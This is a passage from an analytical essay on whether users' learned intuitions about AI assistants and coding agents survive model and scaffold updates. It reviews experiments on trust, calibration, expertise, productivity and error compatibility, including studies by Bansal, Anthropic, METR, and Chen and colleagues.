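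Users may also change their opinion of an AI without changing how they use it. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which people were about as likely to adopt an AI's recommendations whether or not its explanations changed during an update, although the change could affect how much they trusted it. A doctor might trust the new model less and still accept its advice about elderly patients.

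Hatherley interprets the game as showing that performance drops and then recovers, with most of the danger while users are still adjusting. That fairly describes what happened to the workers, but they had unusually good conditions for recovering, because a worker who accepted bad advice immediately lost 16 cents. The programmer gets no such signal from a test she hasn't read. A bad test may pass whatever the code does, and she may not find out until a customer reports a bug the test should have caught.

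People also build their trust into software, which doesn't adjust by itself after an update. Srivastava and colleagues describe a company that scans receipts and keeps a list of fake business names found on fraudulent ones, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. An update makes the scanner better overall but more likely to read those zeros as letters. "G00gle" becomes "Google", which isn't on the list, and the fraudulent receipt goes through. The programmer does something similar if she sets a permission rule that lets her agent write and run tests without asking. She might become suspicious after one bad test, but the rule won't change until she edits it.

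### How far the game resembles work with an agent

The best evidence that updates can make experienced people do worse comes from an artificial game played by paid online workers, in which the AI's mistakes followed simple rules and the workers got immediate feedback. The AI gave advice about one object at a time and took no actions. The design was reasonable because in a real workplace the researchers could not have controlled the AI's accuracy, and differences in skill between experts might have hidden the effect of the update.

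Some of these differences could make the harm look larger in the game than it would be in real work. The game's workers could learn a rule as clear as "blue squares" and then depend on it completely. An agent's mistakes are probably harder to summarise, so many users may have only a vague idea of where they occur and may never stop checking altogether. An update would then have less learned trust to break. The programmer can also glance at a test and notice that something looks odd, while the workers could judge an answer only by what they knew about the AI.

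Self-driving software is closer to an agent, because the AI acts. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) recounts how, after Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023, one driver's car suddenly swerved towards the median at high speed, and the driver had to take over to avoid a crash. Several others reported similar problems. These anecdotes don't show how often the earlier version did the same, but they do show that users may have little time to relearn anything when the AI acts first.

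Mohanty and colleagues' experiment partly tested whether people benefit from a better AI that arrives unannounced. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War, using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random for each of eight searches. By itself, the newer model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one. People recognised 63% of the correct matches among their search results when using the newer model, compared with 56% when using the older one, and were no less likely to pick the wrong person. The 63% doesn't include the benefit of having more correct matches in the results, so the total gain was probably larger.

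People gained from the better model, though less than they might have, and the experiment showed no drop like the one Bansal and colleagues found. But it wasn't designed to produce one. With only eight searches and a model that could change before any of them, nobody had time to learn where either model made mistakes and stop checking its work elsewhere.

Bansal accepts that mental models matter less when people can check an AI's answer quickly and well, because they don't need to predict when it will be wrong. The programmer can see within seconds whether a page loads, but it takes her longer to check whether a test covers the cases that matter. If an agent wrongly deletes a column from a live database, even a quick check of the result comes too late, so she has to expect the mistake or read the command before it runs.

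## The view that general skill carries over even when knowledge of one model does not

After an update, the programmer may no longer know which of her agent's database changes will go wrong, but she still knows what a correct one looks like. She knows which column billing reads from, how to test a change on a copy of the database, and how to describe a job unambiguously, and she can use all of this with the new model.

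Some evidence suggests that experienced users are effective mostly because of general skill, and that this skill survives updates while knowledge of one model's quirks, such as its mishandling of database changes, becomes outdated. If so, an update would harm someone who supervised her agent well because she understood databases much less than someone who had mainly memorised the agent's habits.

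### Domain knowledge in 400,000 coding sessions

The strongest evidence comes from people working with a real agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had Claude read each session and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude looked at how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked it to verify, and which of them tended to correct the other.

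The rating reflects the person's expertise in the task, not their job or general ability. A senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if he tells Claude exactly which rules a Python script for reconciling accounts must enforce and catches a case the script gets wrong.

Claude also judged whether people had achieved their goals. A stricter measure, verified success, required hard evidence as well, such as passing tests, committed code or the user confirming that the work was right. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that had the same type of work and subject, a similar estimated value, and the same answer to whether the user had a software job.

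| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, meaning errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. The experts' troubled sessions also involved tasks worth about twice as much, so the novices probably weren't failing because they took on harder work.

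Most of the benefit comes early, with verified success at least 13 percentage points higher for intermediate users than for novices, but only about five points higher for experts than for intermediates. This supports the case for general skill, because many more people can get a working knowledge of databases than can master them. But if an update lowers a competent user's success rate by more than a few points, further study of databases is unlikely to make up the loss.

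A background in coding made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that success depends on understanding the problem, whether or not the user has any training in programming.

### Releases, experience and foresight

Anthropic doesn't break its success rates down by model release, although Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all came out during those seven months. A breakdown would test the view directly, because the gap between novices and experts should stay about the same from one model to the next if general skill carries over. Comparing sessions within the same month keeps the effect of a better model from being mistaken for the effect of user expertise. But the published rates pool all seven months, so a large gap with one model could hide a small gap with another.

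The closest thing to such a test is the five-point gap between software workers and everyone else, which stayed the same over the period while both groups succeeded more often. That is encouraging, but it concerns people's occupations rather than their expertise at the task. In a separate analysis that controlled for "model family", Anthropic found that Claude took about 9% more actions per prompt for each step up in user expertise. However, a family may include several releases, and more actions don't necessarily mean better supervision.

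The comparisons also don't account for how long each person had used Claude Code. When the accountant catches the case that the script gets wrong, he may know his accounts, or he may have seen Claude make the same mistake a month earlier. Claude would probably rate him an expert either way. If people who know their field also tend to use the agent more, some of their advantage could come from knowledge that the next update will make obsolete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have overrated the expertise of users whose sessions went smoothly.

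Even a perfect measure of success would not show whether users foresee mistakes. An expert can succeed by describing a job well enough to prevent a mistake, or by repairing the mistake afterwards, without having foreseen it. A session can also count as a verified success with a mistake still in it, such as the programmer's deleted column, because Anthropic could not see what happened to the code later.

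Another finding from the study suggests why general skill might not prevent such a mistake. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. In the example, the programmer decides to tidy the customer table but leaves the method to the agent, which deletes a column. Her knowledge of databases helps her plan the work, but it can prevent the deletion only if she reads the command or has told the agent in advance what to keep.

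### Prompting advice that expired

Some widely taught techniques for writing clear instructions have not lasted, even though clear instructions are supposed to be part of the skill that carries over. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is the edited transcript of programmer and blogger Simon Willison's interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic. In his notes at the top, Willison says that adding examples to a system prompt (the standing instructions in the scaffold) is no longer best practice for models like Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and that lists of things not to do can make the results worse.

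Shihipar said that models from around the time of Opus 4 needed a lot of examples, and that removing them later helped because Claude "was just more creative than the examples we gave it". His team also cut back on prohibitions. He said Claude reacts to them very strongly, and they can confuse it when they conflict with a later user request. Willison replied that giving examples was one of the top tips he offered people, and Shihipar said he had been surprised too.

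Shihipar gave more detail in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. This is good evidence that most of the old instructions had become unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they did harm. OpenAI claims in its advice for GPT-5.6 models, which Willison quotes, that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its own tests of coding agents. Both companies were testing their own products.

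One of the deleted rules was that Claude should, by default, write no comments, the notes that explain code to human readers. Anthropic had added the rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, so it reflected knowledge of one generation's mistakes. Newer models had better judgement about comments, but the rule still discouraged them from explaining complicated code that needed explanation. Anthropic replaced it with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

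The programmer's standing instructions may well contain similar rules, each added after the old model made a mistake. A new model may follow them more closely than the old one did, as happened with Opus 4.7. To update them, she would have to remember why she wrote each one and check whether the reason still holds.

This doesn't refute the view that general skill carries over, because the advice that replaced the old techniques is very general. Wu suggested asking how a well-intentioned person might misread an instruction, and softening it until it is true in every case. That would have been good advice for writing to an older model, and it is good advice for writing to a colleague. In addition, Shihipar's warnings are mainly about standing instructions, which apply to many requests the writer can't foresee. An example may still help in a single request about one job.

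The skill of saying exactly what you want seems to outlast particular techniques for saying it, but people learn the two together and may not be able to tell them apart. Willison had thought of giving examples as a general principle, but its usefulness turned out to depend partly on the model. Examples may still suit other models, because Wu said that each model now has its own system prompt and that older models still get the long one. A user who switches between an old model and a new one might need to write differently for each.

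### Knowing how to check and knowing where

The habit of checking results has a similar weakness. The programmer's skill at testing a database change survives an update, but her sense of where to apply that skill may not, because she learned that from the old model's mistakes.

Willison told Wu that he trusted Opus 4.8 to write a certain simple kind of database query service without close review, but didn't know how to build up trust in Fable quickly. Wu replied that her team runs its whole set of tests on every new model before relying on it. This method carries over from one model to the next, but a programmer working alone is unlikely to have a set of tests like Anthropic's.

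She could instead choose what to check by how much damage a mistake would do rather than by how likely it is. A deleted column breaks billing whichever model deletes it, so a list of the most damaging mistakes would stay valid after an update, because it depends on her knowledge of her own systems. The list wouldn't help her catch a test that looks harmless but fails to cover something important, and there may be too much work that could do serious damage for her to read it all.

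Sometimes a skilled user also can't tell whether the AI's work is right. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who spent weeks following an AI into designs that seemed productive and then collapsed. The developer wrote that even a deep understanding of the problem wasn't enough when the task had no objectively checkable answer. Tests can check code, but people can argue about a design for decades. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that expertise helps most with work that is easiest to verify.

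Expertise can even become a disadvantage when the AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters choosing whom to interview with help from an AI that made recommendations but took no actions. According to Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, and Dell'Acqua randomly gave them either no AI or one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI because they were more likely to think for themselves and improve on its advice. With a higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

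In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins finds it unclear what drove the study's main result and doubts it would replicate. If the pattern is real, though, an update could make a good habit harmful. Suppose the programmer rewrites many of her agent's database changes because she is better at them than the old model was. If the new model is better than she is, her rewrites will introduce mistakes. Testing the agent's work without rewriting it would only take her time, so that is probably the habit that carries over safely.

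### An impression that follows the AI from task to task

People may also carry over something vaguer than skill, a general feeling that an AI is good or bad. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this with 240 American adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each participant worked with what appeared to be one AI assistant on three tasks in random order: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

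Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. Before the first round and after every round, they also estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, it tended to be about three points higher at the start of the next. For example, someone who finished a task thinking the AI was right 85% of the time would be expected to start the next about 15 points higher than someone who had finished at 35%.

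Personality could explain some of this. People with a greater tendency to trust automation gave higher starting estimates on every task, which makes a person's successive estimates similar even if they learn nothing. The main analysis allows for differences between people, but each person changed tasks only twice, which is little data for measuring those differences. The random task order provides more convincing evidence that experience of one task affects expectations of another. Chance decided how accurate an AI people had just seen, and that accuracy also predicted their next starting estimate, provided the analysis left out their own estimate from the end of the previous task.

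Within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Biswas and colleagues worked out the right distance from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here it gives a step of

$$\Delta=\frac{f-m}{n_0+t}$$

where *f* is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the person's estimate before that answer, and *t* counts the answers seen so far. The number *n*₀ stands for how firmly the person held the starting estimate, as if it came from that many earlier answers. The researchers inferred it by asking participants what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 70% with an *n*₀ of 4 and then sees a wrong answer should drop by 0.7/5, or 14 points, to 56%. Participants typically moved about half that far, which here would leave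 the person at about 63%.

These two habits make each other worse. People who start a new task with too high an estimate correct it slowly, and participants with higher estimates were more likely to let the AI answer. The participants also had better conditions for learning than the programmer, because they saw the correct answer after every round.

The researchers say that a rational person would have carried nothing over, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because the assistant was supposedly the same throughout, and an AI's success at one task is some reason to expect success at another. In this experiment, that inference misled participants. After the task on which the AI was right 90% of the time, they faced one on which it was right 30% or 60% of the time, an average of 45%. After the 30% task, the average was 75%. Better performance on one task therefore predicted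 worse performance on the next, which participants had no way of knowing. How much users should carry over depends on how closely a real AI's abilities at different tasks are correlated.

Impressions may also spread from one AI to another. Biswas and colleagues cite *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) as showing that when one algorithm performs poorly, people become less willing to use unrelated ones. By their account, this happens because the failure lowers people's sense of what humans and AI can achieve together. *One Bad Apple* is a short conference paper on a survey-based experiment, and its abstract doesn't state a result, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the effect is real, a bad experience with one release could make users avoid a later one that had fixed the problem.

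Neither experiment used an agent or updated its AI partway through. Biswas and colleagues changed the task and kept the AI, so their result is most relevant to the programmer's move from an internal tool to the payments system. She may check the agent's payments code lightly because its tests were good, or distrust all of it because of one deleted column. People generalise similarly from single answers. An agent's performance can also change with its scaffold, so even "this model is good at tests" may stop being true when she runs the same model in another company's coding tool.

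She can tell the two kinds of carry-over apart by asking whether a belief would still hold if a different AI, or a new colleague, did the work. "Billing needs that column" and "try a change on a copy first" would still hold, but "the agent's tests don't need reading" might not, because it was about only one agent on one kind of work. On the payments system or with a new model, it is at best a reasonable first guess, and she would have to read some of the new tests to check it.

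## Whether experience makes users' expectations accurate in the first place

How much users lose in an update depends on how accurate their expectations were before it. After half a year with her agent, the programmer believes its tests are good and accepts them without reading them. She may have been wrong all along. If one test in ten checked nothing useful, she would have had little chance to find out. In that case, an update couldn't make her belief false, because it already was, and it could even make it true if the new model happened to write better tests.

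People can learn to predict when an AI will make mistakes, but the good evidence for this comes from simple games. The evidence from people working with coding agents is mostly about how much time the agents save.

### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Some AI systems report how confident they are in each answer, and users can learn how far to believe them. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its reported confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could beat chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

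Each participant got one of four versions of the AI at random, and every version was right half the time. The standard version was probably right whenever it reported more than 50% confidence. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident version and about 25% for the underconfident version. The reversed version was more confident when it was wrong.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
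|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident AI mistook 62% of its wrong answers for right ones. By the end, they mistook only 19%. The average for the reversed version does not show how divided that group was. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of its members still scored 60% or lower, compared with fewer than 15% of people with the other versions.

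Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into a belief *v* that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's number at face value. After each round, *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the person adjusts both quantities in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

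$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v)\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* differ between people and between right and wrong answers. Participants with the overconfident AI started with *b* at about 0.6 and *w* at about 0.5, so when it reported 80% confidence, they put its chance of being right at about 79%. If that answer turned out to be wrong, their belief would fall to about 71% at their average learning rates. By the last round, *b* had fallen to about −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. When the AI reported 60% confidence, they now put its chance of being right at about 32%, whereas at the start they would have put it at about 69%.

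Participants could have improved much more. The experiment was set up so that the overconfident AI was right only about 1% of the time when it reported 60% confidence. Someone who knew the pattern could have used the AI's confidence to judge 97% of its answers correctly, and few warning signs in real work are that reliable. Participants also got immediate feedback, and most finished in about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers note that they didn't test whether people retain what they learn or can transfer it to another setting. After an update, users would need at least to transfer what they had learned.

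Users of coding agents can also ask how sure the agent is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of the chance of success with their results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of tasks, Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and the estimates were systematically too high for all three. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any code was written and 78% partway through the work.

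Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to discount that kind of overconfidence. But discounting helps only if the agent is more confident about jobs that go well than about jobs that go badly. If it reports 75% confidence every time, the programmer can learn its average success rate from experience, but she can't use the number to decide which job to check.

### Which patterns of mistakes people can learn

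Bansal and colleagues ran their box-sorting game without the update at round 75 to find out which error boundaries people can learn. One worker's AI was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money by trusting it on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, but then accepted a wrong recommendation on another small red circle, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. This took her about 45 rounds, and each wrong recommendation she accepted cost her 16 cents.

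Workers earned more when the AI's mistakes followed one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they followed two, such as red squares and small circles. Earnings also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. The effect of adding a condition to a single rule is less clear. In their shorter paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues report that rules with fewer conditions are easier to learn, but in the experiments on mental models, earnings rose with the number of conditions. Both could be true, since a rule that covers only small red squares may be hard to learn but do little harm to the earnings of workers who haven't learned it.

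The researchers then made the mistakes partly random:

| Chance of error where the rule applies | Chance of error elsewhere | Workers making the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose towards 100%, but learning was harder |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

People coped with an AI that was sometimes right where they expected mistakes, but not with one that also made mistakes where they expected none. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each group, which probably makes the successes look better than they were. It also makes the failure in the last row more convincing, because even the better workers didn't learn.

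The payments may explain part of that failure. The AI in the last row was right 85% of the time when the rule didn't apply, so accepting its advice in those cases earned an average of 1 cent a round (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents for the fully predictable AI. Some workers may have understood the rule well enough but seen little point in acting on it.

### Which pattern an agent's mistakes resemble

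Suppose the programmer's agent gets one in six database changes and one in fifty tests wrong. It makes mistakes on both sides of her boundary, as in the version of the game that workers couldn't learn, and its error rates on the two sides differ by only about 15 percentage points, compared with 70 in the game. Of a hundred programmers who started with this agent, about 16 would see their first ten database changes all go well, and they might reasonably conclude that it was good at databases.

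She has some advantages over the workers in the game. She understands the work and can often see why a change failed, so one failure may teach her as much as several would teach someone who saw only "right" or "wrong".

Agents' failures are also partly predictable. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that features of the instructions, the existing code and a known correct solution could be used to predict how often coding agents would succeed at a task. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026) used features of the task and the agent's model and scaffold to predict an agent's chance of success on tasks that no agent had yet tried.

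An agent's mistakes therefore have patterns to learn. But both predictions came from statistical models, which can weigh many features at once, and Bansal and colleagues found that people did worse as the number of features grew. The programmer also doesn't have a correct solution to look at before the agent starts.

Some of the signs the programmer might use to predict failure are unreliable. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 500 tasks that every agent in the study had attempted. No agent solved some of the tasks that needed only a simple code change, because making the right change required understanding how the parts of the program fit together. Run length was also an ambiguous sign, since longer runs were associated with failure or success depending on whether the analysis controlled for task difficulty or for which agent was working. One plausible reason is that hard tasks take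 longer and fail more often, while careful agents also take longer because they check more. If the programmer learned from a mixture of tasks that long runs mean trouble, she might end up interrupting the careful agents.

The same study found that agents that gathered information before editing, and checked their work more, succeeded more consistently. This partly supports the programmer's belief that database changes go badly when the agent hasn't first opened the file describing the database's structure. The support is only partial because the finding compares different agents, and the same difference may not separate one agent's good runs from its bad ones.

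### Judging an AI by a few of its answers

Users also form expectations about work they have never seen an AI do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. The chat models they used are now old. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, on questions from 79 tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic.

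For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did generalise, the models often failed on questions that a person who had given the first answer would get right. Llama 2 solved an economics problem but got basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

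Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight models. If *y* is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be correct, the person's score on one question is

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

A larger *α* gives more weight to doubting the answers that turn out to be wrong. Setting *α* to 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, while setting it to 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at *α* = 1 (0.569) and lowest at *α* = 99 (0.379). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

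The evidence that GPT-4 was worse in this respect is weak. In the second case, the best model, a much smaller one called Alpaca, scored 0.392, and the researchers had sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so the gap could be due to chance. The more striking result is that every model scored below 0.4 when *α* was 99. That score is roughly people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong, so people would have given each model about a 60% chance of being right on those questions. They had seen only one answer, though, and someone with months of experience might do much better. There seems to be no follow-up with newer models.

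Vafa and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a more capable model can leave its users with more wrong answers. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another does arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people find easier. The second is right wherever the first is, so replacing the first with the second would be a globally compatible update in Bansal and colleagues' sense. But a user who sees the new model handle multivariable calculus may start giving it all her math problems, including the single-variable ones that neither model can do, and get more wrong answers than before.

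The programmer could make the same mistake if a new model successfully reorganised her whole database and she then stopped checking the small column changes it still sometimes gets wrong. A compatible update protects the trust she already has, but it doesn't stop her from trusting the new model too widely because of its successes.

### Beliefs about how much time an agent saves

People with long experience of a kind of work can still misjudge how AI affects it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used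 Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The trial measured beliefs about speed rather than errors, and speed is probably harder to learn. A developer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so she lacks the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs. But the programmer does see when her agent breaks a test. She could be quite wrong about how much time the agent saves her and still know which of its database changes to read. The developers in the trial also had less experience with their tools than with their projects, and only 44%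 had used Cursor before.

METR (2026) later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

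METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. One avoided submitting tasks he expected to take two hours with AI and 20 without. Developers were most confident that AI would help with the withheld tasks, so the trial lost many of the cases that would have best tested their judgment.

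Experienced users still report large gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers, who had used coding agents for an average of seven months, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

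Another METR analysis (2026) used a language model's estimates instead of users' own. The model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Because the time without AI is still a guess, the analysis can't show whose beliefs are accurate.

### Asking users to predict an agent's success

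The most direct test would be to ask experienced users, before an agent starts a job, whether it will succeed, then compare their answers with what happens. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. *SWE-chat* (2026), a paper that presents a collection of real sessions with coding agents, describes the understanding of how people work with these agents as "largely anecdotal".

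*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) comes closest to testing this, but it measured developers' success with an agent, not the accuracy of their expectations. Three developers who had used Cursor before resolved three of four issues between them with its agent, while the others resolved 13 of 25. If the experienced developers had failed to resolve one more, their success rate would have been 50%, slightly below the others' 52%. Even a large difference might only have meant that they wrote better instructions.

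Researchers could test this properly by asking the programmer before each job how likely the agent is to make a mistake, and asking the same question of someone who knows databases equally well but has never used her agent. If her predictions were no better than that person's, she would have learned little about the agent's particular mistakes in half a year of using it, and would have little to lose in an update. Someone else would also have to check the tests she accepts without reading, because a mistake she never finds would otherwise count as a correct prediction.

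## How much an agent's mistakes change with a new model or scaffold

Suppose the programmer can usually tell which jobs her agent will get wrong. How much of that knowledge survives an update depends on how many of those jobs the updated agent still gets wrong. Launch announcements rarely help her find out, because they mostly give an average score for each version, which doesn't show which mistakes are new.

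Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, a study by researchers at Apple, measured a case in which the averages hide almost everything. They fine-tuned two generations of Meta's open language model, Llama 1 and Llama 2, for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the old version got 72.74% of questions right and the new one 72.91%. Yet the new version got 10.27% of all the questions wrong that the old one had got right. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

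| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 62.47% | 10.27% | 72.74% |
| **Old version wrong** | 10.44% | 16.82% | 27.26% |
| **Total** | 72.91% | 27.09% | 100% |

The top right cell holds the new errors. The totals alone don't determine how many there are, since they are consistent with either no new errors or new errors on 27.09% of the questions. The compatibility score, the top left cell divided by its row total, is about 0.86.

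To fill in such a table for an agent, researchers need to give both versions the same tasks and record each result separately. To measure the effect of the model alone, they also need to keep the scaffold fixed.

### Chance differences between runs

One run of each version isn't enough to show whether an update changed an agent's mistakes, because the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software. On one of its tasks, an expense reimbursement, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A researcher who compared single runs could have found a large improvement or decline in either model without any update.

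Chance alone can make an agent appear to make new errors after an update. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and a researcher runs it twice, mistaking the second run for a new version. On average, the agent will succeed the first time and fail the second on 16% of tasks (0.8 × 0.2), which looks like a bad update. Now suppose the agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks, always fails at 10%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its average success rate is still 80%, but only 5% of tasks will look like new errors on average. How many new errors appear by chance therefore depends on how many tasks are borderline for the agent, which its average success rate doesn't show.

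Even an agent's average score varies between runs with the same model and scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of two points on this benchmark takes about nine runs, and detecting one point takes about 36.

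Comparing two runs of the old version shows how much an agent's mistakes vary without an update, and the new version's differences can then be measured against that baseline. Few comparisons include this check.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. On questions from opinion polls, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so most of the change came from the update. But opinion polls have no right answers, so these changes weren't new errors.

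On the medical licensing exam, which has right answers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version had corrected some old errors and made new ones. That is likely, but the figures don't prove that it corrected any. The drop in accuracy requires new errors on at least 4.2% of the questions, and the share of changed answers allows at most 8.2%. If the new errors were only 4.2%, GPT-4 would have corrected none of its old ones, and the other changes would have been from one wrong answer to another.

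The widely reported result, from the first version of the paper, was that GPT-4 had become much worse at saying whether a number was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. In their view, neither version was testing for factors, and the update had replaced one guess with the other. They argued that a model's behaviour can change a lot while its capabilities stay much the same.

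Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the March version seemed to recognise both kinds fairly well. Both results can be right, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which the new test included. Most composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version could have identified the easy ones and guessed on the rest.

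Who was right about capability matters less for users' learned intuitions. Someone who had learned that GPT-4 was too ready to call a number prime would have been misled by the June version either way. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability, because the prompts and routines users have developed may stop working. OpenAI employees accepted part of this in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, writing that most measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

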